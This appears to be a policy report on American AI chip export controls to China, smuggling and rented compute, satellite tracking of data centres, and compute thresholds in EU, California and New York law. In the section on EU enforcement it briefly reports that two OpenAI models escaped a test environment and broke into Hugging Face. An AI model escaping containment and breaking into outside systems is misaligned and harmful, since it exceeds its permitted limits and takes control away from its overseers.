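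A year later the department closed this gap. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes rules that took effect on 17 November 2023, which kept the licensing requirements for all of China and extended them to more chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's computing speed but fast memory, so it suits inference much better than training.

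At the time, the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) predicted that the gap between the chips on legal sale in China and those available elsewhere would grow, because the limits were fixed while chips outside China would keep improving. It also expected more smuggling, since the number of restricted chips worldwide would rise quickly. In December 2024 the department extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs for its own AI chips.

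Chinese companies could still get chips through other countries. The Biden administration tried to prevent this in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It would also have capped how many chips many countries could import and put export controls on the weights of some closed models. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains that by restricting everyone and then granting exemptions, the government could make data-centre operators report where they had installed chips and where they kept the weights of closed models.

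*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, describes the rule as trying to balance several competing aims in a single formula. CSIS contrasts it with the earlier controls, which simply targeted China and a few other countries. Chip companies and allied governments protested the rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce it.

### Reversals over the H20 and H200

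The new administration was less consistent about sales to China itself. In April 2025 it required licences for the H20, after China had already imported almost $18 billion worth, but it reversed this decision in July. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China in the months between. After the reversal, China restricted H20 imports itself.

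The next change, in January 2026, covered a much more powerful chip, the Nvidia H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, had previously presumed that it would refuse applications to sell the H200 to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it would consider each application on its merits.

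Few of these chips seem to have reached the mainland. In November 2026, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. Chinese technology companies wanted them, but Beijing was reluctant to become more dependent on American technology. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the Chinese government was now the one keeping the chips from Chinese developers.

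On 19 November the US government tightened the rules again, this time to limit renting chips abroad. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called this the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. The new rules also formally rescinded the diffusion rule, which the government had never enforced.

### The rules in December 2026

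The January rule and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published in November, contain most of the current policy on AI chips for China:

| Transaction | Current American rule |
|---|---|
| Selling a chip more powerful than the H200 class to a buyer in China | The bureau presumes that it will refuse a licence |
| Exporting an H200-class chip from the United States to a buyer in China | Case-by-case review if the exporter meets the conditions |
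| Selling advanced chips to a Chinese company's operations in other countries | The seller needs a licence, and the bureau presumes that it will refuse |
| Supplying a data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies a "significant" amount of computing | The supplier needs a licence, with case-by-case review |
| Selling advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | The seller needs a licence, unless the buyer is an American company and the seller reports the sale |

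The limits use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 or H200 carries out about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

Case-by-case review applies to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below a set limit. Nvidia's newer B200 does not qualify because its TPP is about 36,000.

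Under the January rule, an exporter of H200s has to certify that the sale won't delay any American customer's order. Its shipments of the chip to China can't exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The exporter must also list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The rule therefore gives officials information they wouldn't get from a complete ban, though only about chips companies buy legally.

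Oddly, a Chinese company may be able to buy H200s for a data centre in China, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will by default refuse a licence if the same company wants them for a data centre abroad. Guidance issued on 31 May confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign operations still needed licences, even while the government was not enforcing the diffusion rule (BIS, 2026).

The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to design a chip and have a foreign factory make it. Factories abroad must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip. The rule leaves designers in countries such as China with fewer ways to show that their chip is not restricted.

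Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a "significant" amount of rented computing as a combined total processing performance of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H100s. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, which 760 such chips could have completed in about five months. Kimi K3 would have taken between one year and just over three, depending on how much training data Moonshot used. The threshold leaves room for ordinary business use and training on the scale of late 2024, but not for a competitive training run in 2026.

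Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a large training run among several linked sites. Separate experiments at unconnected sites would be harder to catch. The rule exempts the commercial recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue.

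### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about as much computing power as xAI had at the time. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which describe nearly 300,000 diverted H100 equivalents. Epoch AI lowered that total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It guessed that about a quarter of the diversion had been detected, but the true share could be from 10% to 80%. This method gives a median of 530,000.

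The second estimate starts from the sellers. Reporters found dozens of distributors in China openly offering restricted chips, which is legal there. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of distributors by the likely sales of each, then added chips that buyers had smuggled in without a distributor, for a total of 700,000. The two estimates are close, which is reassuring, although both depend on investigative reporting and on guesses with wide ranges.

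Nearly nine-tenths of the alleged diversion comes from two cases. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company, though the indictment explicitly mentions only $510 million worth reaching China. In the other, Bloomberg found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could account for at its sites. Epoch AI considers this evidence weaker and allows for the possibility that none of those chips went to China.

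Trade statistics offer a way to check for smuggling that doesn't depend on catching anyone. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' trade records often differ for innocent reasons, but this $3.2 billion difference is very large. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that sum would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents.

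CNAS (2025) collected reports from inside the smuggling trade. One smuggler handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, and several Chinese start-ups and resellers said restricted chips were easy to get. But smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and in one of the larger cases, about $50 million of hardware sold for $103 million.

### Rented chips and Huawei's chips

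Chinese companies can rent chips instead of smuggling them. Until November 2026, American rules generally allowed them to use data centres outside China, with restrictions on particular users and purposes. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could have been renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents. The upper figure assumes they rented almost everything that American laboratories did not. Actual use is probably far below that, since the five leading American developers together used fewer than 9 million in December 2025.

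Even the lower figure is about as large as the smuggling estimate. Cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, and they don't seem to tell the American government either. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government can't enforce its existing policies without making cloud companies check who their customers are. The November rule partly does this by requiring data centres to investigate whether Chinese companies own or control their customers.

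Domestic production has grown, and in 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of new AI computing power in China, partly because official Nvidia sales had stopped. This comparison uses the chips' advertised speed, which may overstate Huawei's computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that figure could fall to about 1% by 2028, because Nvidia's output is growing faster. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest.

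The controls on chipmaking tools and memory therefore seem to have worked better than those on finished chips. A lithography machine is the size of a bus and needs its maker's engineers to maintain it, whereas a smuggler can hide a few servers in an ordinary shipment.

### American and Chinese totals

The main estimates of Chinese computing power are easier to compare in a common unit:

| Source of computing power | H100 equivalents | Date |
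|---|---|---|
| Chips that China imported legally or made itself | About 1.2 million | End of 2025 |
| H20s, included in the row above | 220,000 | Up to the April 2025 ban |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | End of 2025 |
| Computing rented from American cloud companies | 670,000 to 9 million | 2026 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | November 2026 |
| For comparison, OpenAI | 1.7 million | December 2025 |

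On the median estimate of smuggling, all the AI chips in China at the end of 2025 together had only slightly more computing power than OpenAI used. The chips in Hong Kong would increase China's total by about a third if Beijing let them in.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled or rented chips, and that their share had been falling. Smuggled chips add another 3% or so. Using customs records, Epoch AI later estimated that about 10% of all AI compute since 2022 had ended up in China and 72% in the United States, roughly seven times as much. The two estimates of China's share agree fairly well.

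National totals may exaggerate the gap between individual developers, because each country's chips are divided among many companies and uses. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI, makes this argument about a future in which America has five times China's compute. It predicts that China would still be only three to six months behind, because the Chinese government could concentrate the country's chips in one project while American companies continue to compete.

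In that scenario, two-thirds of China's AI compute goes to a single national project. Based on end-of-2025 figures, the project would have had about 1.25 million H100 equivalents, slightly more than Anthropic used. But this would have taken chips from most other Chinese companies, and there was little sign of such a project in 2026. Moonshot and Z.ai were still releasing competing models in the autumn.

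### Two readings of Chinese success

Critics of the controls point out that DeepSeek released R1 just over two years after the October 2022 rules, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 eighteen months after that. Both models were within months of the frontier. Some critics conclude that Chinese companies got the chips they needed anyway. Others accept that chips were scarce but argue that scarcity forced Chinese researchers to become more efficient. Hwang predicted this effect in 2018, and Moonshot's president has described it at her own company.

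Defenders reply that a chip shortage limits how much a developer can do long before it stops the developer from training a good model. CSIS conceded in early 2025 that DeepSeek might have changed the situation somewhat, but maintained that China still faced severe compute bottlenecks. On this view, the shortage would show up as rationed services, small experiments and a growing disadvantage as older chips wear out.

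China's share of world compute fell, and smuggled chips sold for more than legal ones. Neither should have happened if Chinese companies had been getting all the chips they needed. CNAS's prediction about the chips on legal sale also held true until the United States allowed the H200. So the controls made chips scarcer and more expensive in China, even though smuggling offset part of the effect.

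Even without the controls, Chinese companies might have bought fewer chips than American ones. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, and they have less access to borrowed money. The controls may partly explain their low revenue, since a company can't sell computing it doesn't have. But some of the fall in China's share must come from the enormous increase in American spending.

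Moonshot's pause on new subscriptions after K3's launch fits the defenders' account, but American companies were also short of chips in 2026, so the pause is weaker evidence than it looks. The size of developers' experiments would be a better test, but developers seldom reveal it. At least two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai, have compute budgets too small for experiments on Anthropic's scale.

The methods that DeepSeek and Moonshot have published lend some support to the argument that chip scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient, though distillation and OpenAI's similarly efficient gpt-oss-120b count against it. Even if scarcity encouraged good ideas, a company with enough chips to use them at full scale would have gained more from them.

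The lag between the two countries' models doesn't settle the dispute. It has averaged about seven months since 2023, with no steady trend. It should have moved towards zero if the controls had failed completely and chips were all that held China back, and lengthened if the controls were having a growing effect. The earlier formula, T = ln k / ln E, predicts a stable lag for a follower with a constant deficit in compute. For a sevenfold deficit, it gives six months if effective compute grows 45-fold a year and nine months if it grows 13.5-fold.

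Defenders of the controls predict a delayed effect, but four years after the first rules, that prediction should come with a date. The models of 2027 and 2028 would be a reasonable test, since Huawei's output is due to fall further behind Nvidia's in those years and the new limits on renting chips will have had time to work. If Chinese developers are still about half a year behind at the end of 2028, without a large new supply of foreign chips, it will be hard to argue that the controls slow their best models by much.

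Beijing has made the test harder to interpret by refusing the H200s. If a Chinese developer runs short of chips in 2027, the cause may be American policy, Chinese policy or both.

### What the controls bought

The same formula gives a rough idea of the time at stake. If a policy increases a follower's deficit in compute by a factor of m, the extra lag is:

ln m / ln E

| Effect of the controls on China's compute | Extra lag if E = 45 | Extra lag if E = 13.5 |
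|---|---|---|
| Halved (m = 2) | 2.2 months | 3.2 months |
| Cut to a fifth (m = 5) | 5.1 months | 7.4 months |
| Cut to a tenth (m = 10) | 7.3 months | 10.6 months |

Progress at the frontier is so fast that even a severe chip shortage delays a follower by only months. The true effect on the best models is probably smaller than these figures, because the formula ignores distillation. A delay of a few months may still be valuable if the leaders use it well, but it isn't the lasting technological superiority that the Bureau of Industry and Security gives as its aim.

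The controls have probably had a larger effect on how much AI China can use. Running models takes chips in proportion to the amount of work, so a shortage reduces how much work gets done rather than briefly delaying it. A country with a seventh of the chips can run far fewer copies of an equally good model, whether for office work, research or hacking. This is a substantial benefit for a government worried about China's military or economic power. The controls do much less to prevent a Chinese developer from building one dangerous model, and once the developer has published a model's weights, they don't restrict its use elsewhere.

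The export controls have lost American chipmakers sales. China bought large numbers of H20s before the 2025 ban, and Huawei now has much of that market to itself. The controls also gave Beijing a reason to depend less on American technology, which would weaken them in the long run if Chinese factories learned to make competitive chips. Smugglers have made a lot of money, and honest data-centre operators in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil now have extra paperwork. The rules have also changed often. The H20 went from legal to restricted and back within four months, which gave Chinese buyers good reason to distrust American suppliers even when sales were legal.

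On balance, the controls have been a worthwhile way to limit the amount of computing power in China, and the restrictions on chipmaking tools and memory have worked best. But the controls have been a poor substitute for authority over Chinese developers, since Washington still can't require Moonshot to test a model or keep its weights closed.

Nobody can say how far ahead or behind Chinese AI would be without the chip limits. Alibaba and Tencent might have bought chips on the scale of Google and Meta, or they might have found too few paying customers to justify it. China might have put less money into Huawei, or just as much, since it was trying to build its own chip industry long before 2022. Officials could at least find out how much computing Chinese companies rent abroad, and the licence applications due by February should give them their first good look at it.

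## What governments can see of training: data centres and compute thresholds

Even when American officials learn how much computing Chinese companies rent abroad, they will probably know little about what those companies train. They don't know much about what companies train in the United States either. The claim that governments can see training has held up only in part. Governments can find the places where most frontier training happens, but they mostly depend on companies to tell them what is being trained there.

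### Finding a data centre

The largest AI data centres can use as much electricity as a city such as San Diego, which uses about 800 megawatts (MW) on average. In September 2026 the largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, where Epoch AI estimated that the computing equipment alone could draw 946 MW. By November a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had passed it with about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

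Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually has to stand outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts use this to help tell an AI data centre from a warehouse in a satellite image. They look for cooling units with large fans, a row of diesel generators for power cuts, and an electrical substation. They often start with only a rough location. For example, after reading that Amazon had built data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, found some likely buildings, and matched them to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

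The cooling equipment also indicates how large the data centre is. Analysts count the units, measure the fans, and work out how much heat units of that kind can remove:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to the computing hardware. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google site in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. The towers' water flow, as given in a permit, converts to about 212 MW.

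American data centres also normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel generators pollute the air, and the application may include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Epoch AI had six sources for the total power of each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with figures from 139 to 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW. It expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. The method can also go badly wrong, as when analysts mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

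Analysts can also use satellite images to track data centres in China, although they have less paperwork to check them against. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when builders began clearing the land. The analysts inferred that buildings were in use from the coloured streaks that spinning fans leave in satellite images and, at one building, from cars parked outside as well. By August 2026 they estimated that the site had 170 MW of IT power and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s.

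Large sites also take between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of total power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). A government that watched for new sites would therefore have plenty of warning.

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is missing because Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and relies largely on public sources, not because it is hidden. A government could find more by demanding records from electricity companies.

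Smaller sites are a more serious gap. Epoch AI generally tracks American sites that will reach at least 100 MW. Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1,200 H100 equivalents per megawatt. At that ratio, a 100 MW site would have about 120,000. If each sustained 400 trillion operations per second, as in the earlier estimate for Kimi K3, then in 24 days (2.1 million seconds) the site could perform:

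120,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 2.1 × 10^6 ≈ 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP

This is the amount of training at which the main American state laws begin to apply. A developer willing to wait three months would need only about 26 MW. Satellites are therefore a reliable way to find the leaders' enormous campuses, which the companies usually announce anyway, but a much less reliable way to find every site where someone could train a model the law covers.

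### What happens inside

Even a perfect map of data centres wouldn't show who uses them. Cloud companies often keep their agreements with AI developers secret, and a site's owner may not be its user. For example, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as the user. It is also hard to tell from the number of chips what they are being used for. Epoch AI calculates that a developer with a million H100 equivalents could run dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. The developer could also use the same chips to answer customers' questions.

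Companies could clear up much of this by publishing a few numbers, but most don't. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed its total computing capacity over time, which grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. These figures cover all of its computing, not the amount used for any particular model.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 (Stanford HAI, 2026), then fell to 40 in 2025. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Some of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added questions and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But an average of 40 is low for an industry that governments expect to regulate partly through disclosure.

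Outsiders have to estimate what the companies leave out. In mid-2025 Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models that had probably taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and rated its confidence in each estimate:

| Confidence | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High precision | 9 | Llama 3.1 405B, Grok-3 |
| Low precision | 14 | GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Speculative | 10 | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro |

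None of the nine high-precision estimates is for a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. For eight of the speculative models, Epoch AI gave no figure, only its reasons for thinking they had passed 10^25. It found another 22 models that were probably below that threshold but could have been above it.

When a developer gives too little information, Epoch AI may infer a model's compute from its benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to study long-term trends, but a regulator needs to know whether a model is above or below a threshold. The method also assumes that models from the same period with similar scores used about the same amount of compute. It will therefore overestimate the compute of an unusually efficient model, which is the kind that a compute threshold is most likely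 to miss.

Outsiders can't estimate the training compute of a model they don't know exists. Epoch AI thought in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) that the public would probably know about the largest models at any given time. By December 2026 the leading companies had stronger models than any they had released, and neither customers nor benchmark sites could test them.

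### Why one large run is a weaker sign than it was

The case for monitoring compute was simplest when a developer trained a model in one long run on one cluster and then released it. The size of that run was a reasonable guide to what the model could do, but it has become a poorer guide for several reasons.

Reinforcement learning now contributes much more to a model's abilities, and much of its computing goes to generating the model's attempts at tasks. This is the same kind of work as answering customers, so it is harder to recognise as training from outside. It also needs less communication between chips than pre-training does, since separate groups of chips can work on separate attempts.

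A larger pre-training run no longer guarantees a better model. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest model, in February 2025. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found it worse at programming than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*). Epoch AI later judged that GPT-5, a much better model, had used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

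Developers can also improve results after training by using more compute for inference. A reasoning model usually does better on hard problems if it runs for longer before answering, and a user can run many copies and keep the best answer. Two customers with the same weights may get quite different capabilities, depending on how much compute they use. A law that counts only training operations treats both cases alike. Because scores also depend on inference, Epoch AI didn't try to estimate the training compute of o1 and o3 from them.

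Finally, one training run may use several buildings. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across multiple clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. This may become more common. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, but Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, a limit that developers will probably reach around 2027. After that, they can only keep scaling at the same pace by adding chips faster, using either bigger clusters or more clusters.

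A developer might be able to hide a training run by spreading it over many ordinary data centres, though not by spreading it over several gigantic campuses. It would have to move a lot of data between the ordinary centres, and for now the leading developers have no reason to accept that inconvenience because they aren't trying to hide their runs.

### Compute thresholds in law

A compute threshold relies on the developer to reveal what satellites can't. The developer has to work out how many operations it used, and if the total is above the line, it owes the government or the public certain information. Four laws or orders have set the main lines:

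| Law or order | Training compute | Additional test for the heaviest duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | In force, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| US executive order of October 2023 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
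| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million | Registration open, with a deadline of 1 January 2027 |

#### The European Union

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning it could do large-scale harm across the European market. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its abilities and number of users.

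Providers of these models must test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce any systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The technical documentation they keep for regulators has to include the training compute, so European regulators can obtain a figure that outsiders have to guess. The figure includes compute used to improve the model before release, including for fine-tuning and generating artificial training data.

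These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with Anthropic's annualised revenue of $47 billion, 3% would be about $1.4 billion. On 24 August the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

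Regulators with legal powers may still not know what is happening. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement of the Act began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

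#### The revoked American order

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, which lets the federal government demand information from industry. Companies training a model above the compute threshold had to report their plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. A lower threshold for biology was meant to cover small, specialised models, though AlphaFold 2 would still have fallen below it.

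The order also required owners of very large clusters to report the clusters' location and total computing power. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s at eight-bit precision, counting only machines in a single data centre. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Since then the federal government has had no general rule requiring American developers to report large training runs.

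#### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish certain information when it releases a new frontier model. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally, so the law covers unreleased models too. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million.

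Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, then signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The definition of a frontier developer published by the New York State Senate matches California's. It counts compute from later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, and it covers developers who have started training and intend to pass 10^26 operations, even if they never finish.

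Under New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer needs a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. It must renew the statement every two years and after certain changes. New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) obliges it to write, publish and follow a safety framework. New York also requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

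New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Amendments to the state's RAISE Act had cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. These fines are small for the companies concerned.

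A similar law in Illinois takes effect in 2027. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Eleven months later, California's law was still in force and New York was preparing to register developers.

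### How many models will cross the lines

Legislators chose these thresholds when few or no models exceeded them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed them by the end of 2028.

They first projected the total compute available for AI. Historical data suggested that it would grow 6.3-fold a year, while another forecast said 3.4-fold. Kumar and Manning gave the second figure three times as much weight:

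(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) / 4 ≈ 4.1

They then assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. They divided it among individual models according to the pattern of earlier years, in which the largest models used nearly all the compute. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for 90% of training compute. They also had to guess what share the largest single run would use, and considered values from 5% to 50%. The number of developers who can carry out a run of that size ranges from many, if the share is small, to hardly any, if it is large.

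Kumar and Manning ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The columns for fixed thresholds are running totals, while the last column counts only each year's new models.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP | Within a factor of ten of the largest run |
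|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

The number of models above any fixed compute threshold grows faster each year, but the number close to the largest training run stays at 14 to 16, because that threshold rises as the largest run grows.

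Epoch AI made a separate forecast and got similar results. It expected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. Both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models, so they are not fully independent, and both will miss some obscure models well below the frontier.

Kumar and Manning also checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and the true counts always fell within their intervals. This gives the method less support than it seems to, because they built the forecast with data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the years they tested. Their ranges for 2028 are also so wide that a regulator's workload would be very different at the low end than at the high end.

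The number of models the EU regulates can differ from these totals, because a Chinese model that nobody offers in Europe is outside the EU's rules, while a company that substantially modifies somebody else's model may come under them. The forecast still gives some idea of the AI Office's task. If 77 models are above the European threshold at the end of 2026, there would be about two for each member of the evaluation unit.

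The number of developers grows more slowly. The 33 models on Epoch AI's 2025 list came from 12 organisations, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic built 19 of them. It is much more manageable for a regulator to deal with each company once than with each model separately.

### How a fixed line goes wrong

As developers spend more on training, a fixed compute threshold comes to cover models that are no longer exceptional. Epoch AI's 2025 list includes a model from Aramco, Saudi Arabia's national oil company, at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If each chip costs $2 an hour, as DeepSeek assumed, and performs 400 trillion operations per second, as above, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which many companies could afford. Models of GPT-4's generation crossed the European threshold in 2023, but by late 2026 people could download much better ones.

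The paperwork for such a model costs its developer money and takes up officials' time, but this burden is tolerable if the extra duties are modest. The EU can raise its threshold, and California's technology department must review the state's definitions every year from 2027.

Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error. As algorithmic efficiency improves, developers can train more capable models below the same threshold each year. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have passed 10^26 FLOP, with 4.6 × 10^26. If efficiency triples each year, matching Grok-3 in February 2027 will take 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, it will take 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold as well.

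This had already happened by 2026. Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5, took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. Kimi K3 took between 1.0 and 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP on the earlier estimates, though only Moonshot knows the exact figure. That puts it somewhere between the European threshold and about three times that level, and probably well below the American threshold. SB 53 may therefore impose nothing on the developer of a model that was close behind the leaders and that anyone could download.

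New York's original bill would have partly addressed this problem. The text published by the New York State Senate covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute. It also covered some models made by distilling a frontier model, so a developer could have been subject to the law even if its own training run was small. The state later adopted California's definition, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. That definition has no separate test for distilled models. The original distillation clause would have been hard to enforce, since regulators would have had to prove where a developer got its training data.

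A threshold that moves with the frontier, such as the one Kumar and Manning studied, solves the problem of covering too many models. It makes the other error worse, because it lets through models that would have been at the frontier a year or two earlier. That is acceptable if the main worry is that a new model will do something nobody has seen before, but not if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability. A moving threshold also requires knowing the size of the largest training run, which the leading companies seldom disclose.

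### Hooker's critique and the filter reply

The best-known case against these laws is Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker, a machine-learning researcher who then led Cohere's research laboratory, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so legislators can't use a threshold set today to identify dangerous models in the future.

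One of Hooker's examples was Falcon 180B, a large open-weight model from 2023, which did worse on benchmarks than Meta's far smaller Llama 3 8B from the following year. The usual formula for training compute gives about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama, so the better model used about a fifth as much. Meta had trained its smaller model for longer on better data.

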